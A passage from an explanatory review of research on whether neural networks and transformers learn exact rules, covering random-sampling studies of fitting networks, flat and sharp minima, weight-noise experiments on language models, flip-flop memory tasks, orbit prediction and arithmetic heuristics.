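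Pakman and colleagues allowed each weight only two values, +1 and −1. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights, so there were 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible networks. They wanted to know g(A, Q), the number of these with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The algorithm estimates it as follows:

1. Start with the same estimate of g for every pair of accuracies.
2. Flip a few weights (usually three to nine) and measure the new accuracies.
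3. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise, keep the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by a factor, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
5. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace the factor by its square root and continue. Stop when the factor is almost 1.

The third step lets the walk reach rare networks. If one group contains 1,000 times as many networks as another, the walk accepts a move from the small group to the large one only once in 1,000 attempts, so it spends about the same time in both. Several walks covered overlapping ranges of accuracy and exchanged networks. The longest computation took 645 hours.

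Among networks that fit all the training images, the estimated number of networks peaks at one test accuracy and falls rapidly on either side, so guess and check would almost always return a network near that peak. The table compares guess and check with gradient descent for the smallest design. The last column is the random networks' error rate divided by the gradient-trained networks' error rate, calculated from the published accuracies.

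| Images | Training examples | Random fit | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the training set grows. They compared three network designs on both kinds of image, running gradient descent with either the whole training set or a small batch at each step. In all 12 comparisons, the advantage shrank between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, it shrank in eight and grew in four, though the accuracy of gradient descent varied enough between runs to explain the four increases.

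The trend is less clear in the ratio of errors. On clothing, gradient descent lost some of its advantage by this measure too. On digits, random fits went from making 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent to making 2.2 times as many, so the gap in points shrank mainly because both methods were making fewer errors. Perfect generalisation depends on eliminating the remaining errors, and there is no sign in the digit results that random fits were catching up in this respect.

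The results also show that rare solutions need not be hard to reach. With 600 digits, gradient descent averaged 88.5%, far above the peak at 75.0%. The number of networks falls so quickly away from the peak that networks as good as the trained ones must be a tiny fraction of those that fit. Gradient descent still found them consistently, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

Here, doubling the number of hidden units raised the accuracy of random fits in five of six cases, by up to 2.4 points. Peleg and Hein found almost no effect from width, and Alexander and colleagues proved that width is harmful in their setting, so its effect seems to depend on the design and the task. Pakman and colleagues chose two-valued weights, which are unusual, to make counting possible, and they don't claim to model large networks with continuous weights.

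### Small solutions inside large networks

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) shows mathematically how a generalising solution can fill much of the volume of weights that fit the data in a ReLU network with continuous weights. Buzaglo and colleagues proved a similar result in 2024 for weights limited to a fixed set of values. Both results assume that a small network can compute the rule, at least approximately, and that the network in use is larger.

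The large network can imitate the small one by using a few of its units and switching off the rest. A strongly negative bias keeps a surplus unit's output at zero. The weights on its outgoing connections then have no effect and can take any value. Suppose that each layer has 100 units and the small network needs only five. The connections between two such layers divide up like this:

| Connection | Number | Allowed values |
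|---|---|---|
| Needed unit to needed unit | 25 | Close to the small network's weights |
| Needed unit to surplus unit | 475 | Close to zero |
| Surplus unit to needed unit | 475 | Any |
| Surplus unit to surplus unit | 9,025 | Any |

So 9,500 of the 10,000 weights are free, and one small solution corresponds to a large volume of solutions in the big network. Madhow and Wang call these solutions deep lifts. The other 500 weights must also have some room to vary, because a set of solutions with even one weight fixed exactly has zero volume. The proof therefore requires that small changes to the small network's weights change its output only slightly.

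Wrong networks lose volume as the data grow, because one that is wrong on a share t of inputs fits n random examples with probability (1 − t)ⁿ. Let K be the number of constrained weights, and suppose that each may vary over 1/q of its full range. On average over training sets,

(volume of wrong fits) / (volume of good fits) ≤ (1 − t)ⁿ · qᴷ

The right-hand side shrinks with every example and eventually falls below any chosen level. Ten sets of connections like the one above have K = 5,000, ignoring biases. If q is 1,000 and t is 1%, the right-hand side falls below 1 at about 3.4 million examples. If all 100,000 weights were constrained, it would take 69 million. The free weights therefore reduce the number of examples required for the guarantee by a factor of 20, but that number is still far larger than in any of the sampling experiments.

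For a small network of width w and depth d inside a large one of width W and depth D, Madhow and Wang prove that the error is at most of the order of

w · d · W · D / n

apart from logarithmic factors. The error here is the chance that the output misses the right value by more than a chosen tolerance. The limit grows with W, so a very wide network with a fixed amount of data has no useful guarantee. The theorem is therefore compatible with Alexander and colleagues' proof that width can be harmful.

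A version of the theorem allows some wrong labels, which the network must still fit. In the proof, a few extra units produce narrow spikes that make the output match the wrong labels and leave it unchanged almost everywhere else. If a constant share ε of the labels is wrong, the limit on the error is roughly W · ε. For a network 100 units wide with 1% wrong labels, the limit is about 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Madhow and Wang say their main limitation is the unrealistic learning rule, since nobody could draw such networks in practice.

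### Near misses survive longest

None of the sampling experiments measured the share of fitting weights that compute an exact rule. They recorded average accuracy on images, for which nobody can write down the exact rule. The best random fits that Pakman and colleagues found were right on 77.1% of test digits. The bound in *Deep lifts* falls towards zero as the amount of data grows but never reaches it.

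High accuracy is easier to obtain than perfection because almost-correct functions are the hardest to rule out. Suppose random weights are as likely to compute a near miss, a function that is wrong on 1% of inputs, as the rule itself. After 100 examples, the near miss still fits with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%. If there are ten such near misses, the rule's expected share of the fitting weights that compute one of these eleven functions is only about 1 in 4.7, although all eleven are at least 99% accurate. After 1,000 examples, the near misses have almost certainly been ruled out.

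A function may be wrong only on kinds of input absent from the training data. If it starts out ten times as common as the rule, it stays ten times as common however many examples the network fits. Guess and check would therefore protect against a distribution shift no better than the network's design already does.

Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, do prove a result about exactly zero error. They consider weights drawn at random from all those that fit the data exactly. With probability 1, such a draw computes the rule once the number of examples reaches

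(dimension of the weight space) − (dimension of the set of correct weights) + 1

The dimension of a set of weights is the number of directions in which the weights can vary. Each new example adds an equation that the weights must satisfy, which typically removes one dimension from the set of wrong weights that fit the data. The set of correct weights never shrinks, because correct weights satisfy every equation. Eventually the wrong set has fewer dimensions than the correct one, as a curve has fewer than a surface, and weights chosen at random from the two sets together are correct with probability 1.

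The theorem requires labels without noise, a network able to compute the rule exactly, and smooth activation functions, such as tanh but not ReLU. The inputs must vary continuously, so the theorem does not cover bits or Game of Life boards. The weights must also fit the data exactly. For weights within a small distance ε of an exact fit, Yoshida and colleagues guarantee only an error of order ε², with probability close to 1.

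Zhao, Bai and Zhang's two-unit tanh network has six weights. If one unit matches the target alone, the other can have an output weight of zero, and its remaining two weights can then take any value. The set of correct weights therefore has two dimensions, and the formula gives 6 − 2 + 1 = 5 examples. With five examples, a random exact fit is certain to be correct unless the inputs happen to be a special case. Yet gradient descent from very small starting weights succeeded with some sets of five examples and not with others. So training can miss the correct weights even when they make up practically all of the fitting volume.

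## What do small weight changes reveal about a trained network?

The guess-and-check method samples from all the weights that fit the training data. Researchers can also study the networks close to a single trained network by changing its weights slightly. The results are most relevant to the claim that correct solutions are fragile. They are easy to misread because a change can ruin a network's answers on new inputs without affecting its training loss.

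### Three tests of fragility

The simplest test is to add noise to the weights and measure the error straight away, as Springer and Kenyon did with their trained Game of Life networks.

Another test is to change the weights, retrain the network and then measure the error, as in Blazek and Lin's noise-seeded runs and Springer and Kenyon's sign flips.

Researchers can also measure how far the weights can move before the training loss passes some limit. This measurement uses only the training data, so it needs no test set but cannot detect worse performance on other inputs.

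The earlier two-weight network shows how much the results of these tests can differ. Its rule is to follow the first input, but the two inputs always agree in the training data. If w₁ is 1.0 and w₂ is 0.9, moving 0.1 from w₁ to w₂ makes the network wrong whenever the inputs differ. Testing all four inputs right after the change would reveal the errors, but retraining would not fix them, because the training loss depends only on the sum of the weights. Any amount can move from one weight to the other without raising the loss.

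### Flat minima and local volume

Researchers call a solution a flat minimum if the training loss stays low when the weights move some distance in most directions, and a sharp minimum if the loss rises steeply. They have long hypothesised that flat minima generalise better. One argument is that noise in the weights shifts the boundaries between classes, so the training loss stays low under noise only if those boundaries lie well away from the training examples.

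Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, expressed flatness as a volume. They picked random directions in the space of weights, measured the distance r at which the loss reached 0.1 in each, and estimated

V = ωₙ · E[rⁿ]

Here n is the number of weights, E is the average over directions, and ωₙ is the volume of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1. With two weights, ω₂ is π, so a distance of 3 in every direction gives 9π, the area of a circle of radius 3.

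When a network has many weights, a small difference in the width of a region of weight space becomes an enormous difference in its volume. Huang and colleagues trained an image classifier with 269,722 weights. In a network that size, a region 9% wider in every direction has a volume more than 10,000 orders of magnitude larger.

### One function, different tolerances

In 2017, Dinh and colleagues objected that rescaling a network's weights can change simple measures of sharpness without changing what the network computes. A ReLU unit's output scales with its weighted sum s, so ReLU(10s) = 10 · ReLU(s). Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and its outgoing weights by 1/10 therefore leaves the network's function unchanged.

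But noise of a fixed size affects the rescaled network differently. The table shows a unit with one incoming weight, one outgoing weight, no bias and an input of 1.

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight | 1 | 10 |
| Outgoing weight | 1 | 0.1 |
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Output after adding 0.1 to the incoming weight | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| Output after adding 0.1 to the outgoing weight | 1.1 | 2 |

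Rescaling a unit can also change the local volume. A first-layer unit in the minimal Game of Life network has nine incoming weights, a bias and one outgoing weight. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 stretches the low-loss region tenfold in ten directions and shrinks it tenfold in one, so its volume grows by a factor of 10⁹. The volume stays the same only if the unit has as many outgoing weights as incoming ones, counting the bias as incoming.

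A common remedy is to make the noise proportional to the weights. Increasing either weight in the table by 10% gives an output of 1.1 in both versions. Blazek and Lin scaled their noise to the average weight size in each layer, which corrects for rescaling a whole layer but not single units. Without such a correction, an experimenter could make almost any ReLU network look fragile, including one that computes a rule exactly.

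### Wrong solutions close to a successful run

Ordinary training seldom ends at a network that fits the data but fails on nearly everything else, so Huang and colleagues produced such networks deliberately. They "poisoned" the loss with extra examples from the same source as the training data. If p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer, poisoned training minimises

(1 − β) · (average of −log p on the training data) + β · (average of −log(1 − p) on the extra examples)

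The second term is low when the network gets the extra examples wrong, and β sets its weight.

They applied this to a task with red and blue points in a spiral pattern. They saved the weights after every tenth epoch of an ordinary training run, then started poisoned training from each saved set of weights. The resulting networks had almost perfect training accuracy, but their test accuracy was below 53%, where guessing would give 50%. The ordinary run ended with a test accuracy of 98.5%.

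Huang and colleagues describe the bad solutions as very close to the path of the ordinary run. Their evidence is a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional picture that keeps neighbouring points together but distorts distances, so it's unclear how close the solutions actually are. Even so, the experiment weakens one possible argument from fragility, because wrong solutions near a correct one do not stop training from reaching it. The ordinary loss does not particularly push training towards the wrong solutions.

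Huang and colleagues also compared normal and poisoned training on photographs of house numbers, using networks with the same design and starting weights. Both networks classified every training image correctly, but the normal one scored 97.1% on test images and the poisoned one 28.2%. The regions around good solutions were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones. They conclude that training avoids bad solutions because it is very unlikely to land in the small regions around them.

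If so, training should also miss a good solution when that solution is sharp. To test this, they arranged red and blue points in rings, with a circle as the natural boundary. When the gap between the inner rings was wide, networks consistently found the circle. When it was narrow, two networks trained from different seeds instead picked out individual red points, which kept their boundaries far from the more numerous blue points. The circle still fitted the data, but slight noise would have pushed it across some of the points. This directly supports the idea that training can miss a rule because the solution is fragile, but the evidence comes from only two networks, and the narrow gap may also have made the circle harder to learn for other reasons.

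### Repeated noise and retraining

Poggio, Liao and colleagues (2018), in *Theory IIIb*, tested whether retraining a network repairs the damage done by adding noise to its weights. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, until it made no training errors, which took about 1,800 epochs. They then added noise to every layer, with a standard deviation one quarter that of the layer's weights, and repeated this every 100 epochs until epoch 7,500.

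After each addition, training brought the training loss back to its earlier level, but the test loss kept rising and the weights grew.

Poggio and colleagues attribute this to directions in which the training loss is flat. Gradient descent corrects only changes that affect the training loss, so noise in other directions remains and accumulates like the steps of a random walk. If the noise kept its initial size, 58 additions of noise would shift a typical weight in those directions by √58 × 0.25 = 1.9 times the layer's original standard deviation.

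The mechanism is exact in a simpler model. Poggio and colleagues fitted a polynomial of degree 39 to nine points on a sine wave. The polynomial has 40 coefficients, but nine points can determine at most nine independent combinations of them, so gradient descent never corrects noise in the remaining 31 combinations.

A perfect training score after retraining therefore doesn't show that a network has recovered its earlier function. The image classifier had no exact rule to lose, but the same drift could destroy a rule when the training data don't determine it, as with Blazek and Lin's stripes. In the one-step Game of Life task, such drift would lower the training score, because only the correct rule fits the data.

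The rising test loss is also consistent with Peleg and Hein's finding that gradient-trained networks generalise better than typical networks that fit the training data. It is weaker evidence than theirs, because a random walk with growing weights does not evenly sample the networks that fit.

### The chance of drawing a trained network at random

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured the region in which a network's behaviour stays almost the same. If θ is the trained network's list of weights, a changed list θ′ belongs to the region when

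average over inputs x of KL(f(x; θ) ‖ f(x; θ′)) < 0.01 nats

and the same holds at every point on the straight line between them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' predicted probabilities. The inputs need no labels and can be new to the network.

Some weights don't affect the network's output on any of these inputs, for example those attached to pixels that are blank in every image. These weights can change by any amount, which makes the ordinary volume infinite. Scherlis and Belrose therefore measure the probability that randomly drawn starting weights fall inside the region. Rescaled copies of a network can still get different values, but the difference now reflects how likely each copy is to be drawn at random.

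The estimate starts from distances in random directions, as in Huang and colleagues' method. In a large network with 3.4 million weights, a direction in which the distance is 1% longer counts about 10¹⁴⁷⁰⁰ times as much in the average of rⁿ. The directions with the longest distances therefore determine nearly the whole volume, but a random sample almost never includes them. According to Scherlis and Belrose, the plain estimate is usually millions of orders of magnitude too small.

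The volume estimate can be improved by sampling flatter directions more often and then correcting mathematically for the uneven sampling. Adam's running estimates of gradient size, which the training program already stores, indicate which directions are flat. The corrected method is very unlikely to give a result far above the true volume, so when two versions disagree, the larger estimate is more trustworthy.

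The chance of randomly drawing weights that behave like the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model, has been estimated at one in a number with 360 million zeros, yet gradient descent found such weights.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared a normal and a poisoned image classifier, each with 3.4 million weights. The poisoned classifier had the larger local volume for much of training but the smaller one at the end. The final result agrees with Huang and colleagues' result, although the two studies define the region differently. Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that they do not know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

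### Flatter solutions that generalise worse

Poisoned networks are deliberately trained to generalise badly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) instead compared networks that were all trained on correct labels, but on different amounts of data. It measured every network's volume using the training loss on the same small dataset.

When that dataset was 60 handwritten digits, networks trained on only those digits had larger volumes than networks trained on all 60,000, meaning that random changes to their weights could generally be larger before the loss reached a given limit. Yet these flatter networks classified only 67.5% of test images correctly, compared with 97.7% for those trained on the full set.

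When Fan and colleagues poisoned networks with wrong labels, they found smaller volumes, as the earlier studies had. A model with one adjustable number shows why these results are compatible. It outputs "yes" for inputs above a threshold t, and the true threshold is 9. The original training examples are 0 ("no") and 10 ("yes"). Suppose training places t midway between the nearest "no" and "yes" examples. The last column gives the chance that noise with a standard deviation of 2, added to t, makes the model misclassify at least one original example.

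| Training data | t | Errors on inputs from 0 to 10 | Chance that noise spoils the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two examples | 5 | 40% | 1% |
| Also 8.5 ("no") and 9.5 ("yes"), both correct | 9 | 0% | 31% |
| Also 1 ("yes"), which is wrong | 0.5 | 85% | 40% |

Networks that tolerate more noise generalise better when thresholds 5 and 0.5 are compared, but worse when 5 and 9 are compared. Extra examples restrict the weights whether their labels are right or wrong, so both kinds usually reduce tolerance to noise on the original data. Fan and colleagues found that wrong labels reduced the volume more than the same number of correct ones.

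The comparison also depends on the data that define the loss. When the correct examples at 8.5 and 9.5 are added to the training set, a threshold of 5 no longer fits, and 9 becomes the most tolerant threshold. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern in image classification, where the networks trained on each dataset had the largest volumes on that dataset's loss.

The pattern did not always hold on the spiral task and on arithmetic modulo 97, where networks trained on larger datasets sometimes had larger volumes than those trained on the dataset in question, but the differences were no greater than those between seeds.

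Fan and colleagues' grokking experiment is closest to the question of exact rules. They trained networks with one hidden layer on about a third of the modulo-97 table. Between epochs 500 and 5,000, the training loss hardly changed, test accuracy rose greatly, and the volume shrank steadily. Here the solutions that generalised were sharper than the memorising ones they developed from. Fan and colleagues suggest that a network can carry out a simple procedure and still need precise weights.

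### Random changes to large language models

All these networks are small by current standards. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to the weights of pretrained Qwen2.5 language models and tested them without retraining. They define the solution density as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where s is the model's score on a task, ε is the noise and m is the required improvement.

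With m = 0, a noisy copy only has to match the original. None of the copies of the smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, did so on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 8% did on Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target. For the largest model, with 32 billion weights, 64% of copies matched the original on GSM8K and 60% on Countdown. The share also rose with model size when Gan and Isola required an improvement of five points.

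If noise changed individual answers at random without changing the model's true accuracy, about half of the copies would still match or beat the original on a finite test. So the figures of 60% and 64% mainly show that large models tolerate this noise well.

Yoshihara and Hamade (2026), in *Modular Norm RandOpt*, ran a stricter test on a model with 1.5 billion weights. They made 3,000 noisy copies, chose the one that did best on 200 Countdown problems, and tested it on other problems. It solved 16.2% of them, while the original solved 12.4%. A search that improved the weights step by step, also using 3,000 trials, reached 35.7%, and a majority vote among the 25 best noisy copies reached 38.4%. Useful variants therefore exist near this model's pretrained weights, but the best single one was only slightly better than the original, and most of the gain came from combining 25 of them.

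Yoshihara and Hamade adjusted the noise to the role and sensitivity of each part of the model, because noise of the same size can affect different parts differently. With this adjustment, 100 copies did at least as well on Countdown as 300 copies with uniform noise. So the choice of noise matters in large models too, as the rescaling objection suggests.

A copy can score higher without having found a rule. Gan and Isola report that the copies that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others. In their study, a vote among 50 copies of a 3-billion-weight model scored 86.7% on GSM8K. Of that score, 19.0 percentage points came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from problems it had got wrong.

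Pretraining seems essential. When Gan and Isola applied the same method to models without pretraining, scores stayed near zero at every size. In a small network that predicts the next value of a curve, nearby weights were usefully varied only after pretraining on several kinds of curve.

### When fragility is evidence

Fragility can help explain why training misses a rule or fails to keep it. To show this, researchers would need to take correct and wrong solutions with the same network design and training data, add noise in proportion to the weights, and count the errors before any retraining. If the correct solutions tolerate much less noise, they are probably harder to find by training, as in the experiment with the narrow gap between rings. None of the noise-seeding experiments on hand-built networks included all of these steps.

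Exact solutions can be robust or extremely delicate, so you can't tell from a particular network's fragility whether it computes a rule. The hand-built Game of Life network is fairly robust because its last step only has to distinguish 1 from 0, with the boundary at 0.5. All the weights and biases in its first layer can shift by up to 0.009 at once, in any combination of directions, and the network will still be right on all 512 patterns.

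The ReLU unit that counts brackets has no such tolerance for weight changes. It is exact only if the weight U, which multiplies the previous count, equals 1. Suppose that each bracket adds or subtracts 1 and that U is 0.9999. After ten opening brackets and nine closing ones, the count is 0.99, almost the correct value of 1. After 101 opening brackets and 100 closing ones, it is 0, as if every bracket had a partner. A 0.01% change in one weight therefore breaks the rule, although short training strings would hardly reveal it. The unit is this fragile because brackets can nest to any depth, while the Game of Life network has to handle only 512 patterns.

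## Do transformers and large language models learn exact rules?

The bracket-counting unit has three weights, while current language models have billions. Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or digits, and updates a list of numbers for each token in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads pass on a weighted average of the information at all the earlier tokens.

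Nobody can write down the exact rule behind ordinary text, so the clearest evidence about transformers comes from artificial tasks.

### Remembering a single bit

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) studies one of the simplest rules that require memory. The input is a list of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" stores the bit that follows it, the bit after "ignore" is irrelevant, and the bit after "read" must be the last bit stored. For example, after "write 1, ignore 0, write 0, ignore 1, read", the right answer is 0.

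A two-layer transformer can compute this rule. The study's main networks had six layers and 19 million weights and trained on lists of 256 instructions, about 80% of which were "ignore". On new lists of this kind, nearly every network answered all 26,508 reads correctly.

The harder tests used lists with 98% or 10% ignores. Any such list could also appear in training, but patterns common in these lists are rare there. For example, excluding reads near the start, a run of at least 50 ignores comes before about 36% of reads in the 98% lists. In the training lists, it comes before one read in 70,000, or about 50 of the four million reads in a training run.

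The transformers made scattered errors on both tests, at a rate that varied between seeds and even between steps of the same run. An LSTM with only 133,000 weights, trained for a twentieth as many steps, made no errors in any of 100 runs. The Wilson interval for its success rate is 96% to 100%.

Liu, Ash and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to look for a way to remove the errors. Larger networks and longer training helped a little, but often improved results on one test while worsening them on the other. Randomly switching off parts of the input representation during training cut the errors on the 98% lists about a hundredfold, as did some combinations of this method with a penalty that made attention concentrate on fewer tokens. None of these changes reliably removed the errors on both tests.

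Adding the rare kinds of list to the training data worked best. Even then, only 6 of 25 runs finished without a detected error, and the test no longer used unfamiliar kinds of list. A network that makes no errors in the 353,875 reads in the 98% lists could still have an error rate of up to about one in 118,000.

### Relevance and recency pull against each other

To answer a read, an attention head must find the writes and pick the latest. Many transformers add a score for relevance to a score for distance, and the two can conflict. Suppose a head gives writes a relevance score of 8 and everything else 0, and subtracts 0.2 for each step back in the list. A write 50 steps back scores 8 − 10 = −2, while an irrelevant bit one step back scores −0.2 and gets about six times as much weight. A smaller penalty of 0.02 fixes this, but two writes in a row then get almost equal weights, so the head cannot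 pick out the later one.

*TRA* (Opper, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) removed this conflict by changing the order of the calculation. Its attention heads first discard every token whose relevance falls below a threshold, then measure distance by counting only the remaining tokens. The latest write is then always one step away, however many ignores follow it.

They compared this design with eight others, using four layers and four seeds for each. The table gives the average share of lists with every read correct for five of the nine designs.

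| How the transformer represents position | Ordinary lists | 10% ignores | 98% ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding | 100% | 100% | 72.8% |
| A learned code for each position | 100% | 27.4% | 90.6% |
| No position code | 100% | 0.15% | 99.97% |
| Forgetting Transformer | 100% | 100% | 93.4% |
| TRA | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All five designs look perfect on the ordinary test. The 0.15% is less extreme than it seems, because a list with few ignores contains about 115 reads and a single wrong answer makes the whole list count as wrong. TRA's four successes in four runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%, by the Clopper–Pearson method.

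*PaTH Attention* (2025) describes rotary encoding as the standard choice in recent language models and replaces it with an encoding that depends on the tokens between the two positions being compared. A one-layer model with the new encoding made no errors on ordinary lists and had an error rate of 0.0001% on lists with 98% ignores, compared with 40.3% for a one-layer rotary model. But the rotary model also got 6.9% of reads wrong on ordinary lists, so it had not learned the training task properly.

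A network that carries a memory from step to step, as an LSTM does, is not guaranteed to learn an exact rule either. In *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026), a one-layer Mamba-2 network, which also carries a memory, was perfect on ordinary lists but scored 96.25% on unfamiliar ones. A two-layer version scored 99.05%.

Opper and colleagues also tested longer inputs on two tasks. The model had to find an earlier copy of a symbol and output whatever followed it in the first task, and copy a string in the second. After training on inputs of up to 50 symbols, TRA scored 100% on both tasks at lengths of 50 to 100. At lengths of 200 to 300, it scored 99.3% and 98.2%, while none of the other designs exceeded 4%. The slow decline suggests that TRA came very close to the rules but did not compute them exactly at every length.

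Large language models in 2023 also made mistakes when they had to remember a single bit. Liu, Ash and colleagues tested models with up to 20 billion weights on a story in which Alice switches a light on or off while Bob eats fruit. The larger models could often give the state of the light, but their accuracy fell as the story grew longer. Those models are too old to show how well current ones would do.

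### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

On the flip-flop task, rare inputs reveal that a network has not learned the rule. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a test for networks whose predictions are also accurate on new inputs, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's law of gravity, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million sequences of positions. On new solar systems, its predictions of the next position explained more than 99.99% of the variation, so the typical error was less than 1% of the spread in positions.

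Under Newton's laws, a planet's motion depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together are called the state. A network that has learned these laws should easily learn other quantities that depend on the same state. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained the network further on small datasets of such quantities and examined its predictions for new inputs.

One of these quantities was the force between a planet and its sun,

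F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predicted forces. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not contain the distance at all. When a comparison model received the true state as its input, the same program recovered Newton's formula every time.

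The test can separate a single law from a patchwork because a patchwork that predicts positions well need not give consistent forces. But a network can follow an exact rule for positions without representing forces. The simulation left out the pull between planets, so every orbit was practically an ellipse. A network could predict each orbit correctly by fitting an ellipse to the past positions, as Kepler did before Newton. It would go wrong only if the planets were heavy enough to disturb one another.

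The force test may also require information that the positions do not contain. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, since a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is harder to move by the same factor. The force on the planet, however, is proportional to its mass. The comparison model received the masses directly, whereas the transformer had to infer them from the orbits. This could explain some of the strange formulas. It explains the poor force predictions for our own solar system less convincingly, because the further training there included 1% of the true values.

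### Was the input format to blame?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The numbers representing each token start out random, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001.

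In the trained network, the best straight-line fit to these numbers explained only 86% of the variation in the bins' true positions. A circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly cannot compute distances accurately, let alone 1/r². In a simpler experiment with waves, the unexplained share of the variation grew as V^1.33 with the number of bins V and shrank as D^−1.15 with the amount of data D. Keeping this share constant while doubling the number of bins would therefore take about 2.2 times as much data.

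Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, so that small errors would not build up. The transformer then fitted ellipses to the orbits. When they also limited attention to the most recent positions, its internal numbers came to represent Newton's forces. The last change matters because, over a short time step Δt,

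r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) · Δt²

where r(t) is now the planet's position and a(t) is the acceleration that gravity causes. Two past positions and the acceleration are enough to find the next position. A network that can use only the last few positions cannot continue a long curve, but it can compute the acceleration.

So a transformer can learn something close to the physical law, and the earlier failure was partly due to design. But the researchers chose the short window because they knew that recent positions are enough to apply Newton's law. Their orbits were also simpler, with one planet, a fixed sun and the same strength of gravity throughout. A researcher who didn't know the law might not have made these choices, just as one who didn't know the rules of the Game of Life might not have chosen a polynomial activation function.

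### Enough of the board to find a legal move

Vafa and colleagues also applied their test to the board game Othello, where the state is the position of the pieces. Their transformer learned from lists of moves, and its top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time. They then gave it new tasks that depended only on the board and scored it from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect).

The transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 for treating different move sequences that lead to the same board alike, compared with 0.71 for an untrained transformer. It scored 0.62 for distinguishing different boards, compared with 0.84 for the untrained one. Learning to predict moves had therefore not made the network more likely to rely on the board in new tasks.

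A further experiment suggests why. Networks trained to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong one that still allowed the same legal moves as the true board. A network needs only part of the board to predict a legal move, so the training objective does not reward it for tracking the rest.

### Language-model arithmetic as a collection of cues

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four language models trained on ordinary text, including Llama 3, with 6 to 70 billion weights. They gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =". In the main experiments, all numbers and answers lay between 0 and 1,000, and the model had to give the answer as a single token, without any working.

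To find the important parts of the model, the researchers ran it on one problem but replaced one part's output with that part's output on another problem. If the answer changed, the part was important. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, about 200 units in each of 16 layers accounted for most of the arithmetic. The researchers could match 91% of these units to simple patterns. For example, one unit was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range.

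Combining such cues can identify an answer. Suppose one unit favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two cues leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third leaves only 158, the correct answer.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by switching off all the units that matched one pattern. Accuracy on problems with that pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and less on other problems. If the model had used a single procedure for all additions or subtractions, switching off those units should have affected both kinds of problem about equally. The researchers conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb, rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table.

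Partial cues can still combine into an exact rule, as the five waves do in Nanda and colleagues' network for modular addition. The Llama model got some problems wrong, which counts against it having an exact rule. On those problems, more cues than usual applied, but together they gave the right answer too little support.

The researchers defined the patterns themselves and acknowledge that this may have imposed human categories on the model. They also point out that the usual method for adding long numbers works digit by digit, while these models received a number such as 226 as one token. A model that receives separate digits might work differently.

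The cues developed gradually. The researchers examined published copies of Pythia from different stages of training. At step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest stage they examined where the model had good accuracy, the cues already explained most of its arithmetic. The researchers found no sign of a later switch to a different method like the one seen in grokking.

### From three digits to five thousand

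*Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports that special formats, such as reversed digits and labels for matching positions, let transformers do arithmetic on numbers two to three times as long as those in training, with high but not perfect accuracy.

The paper's own models work through a calculation in many small steps and are not transformers. Gradient descent trains them on records of those steps rather than on problems and answers alone. A later paper, *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), trained models of this type on additions with at most three digits and multiplications with at most five. Several runs then reached the test limits of 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication.

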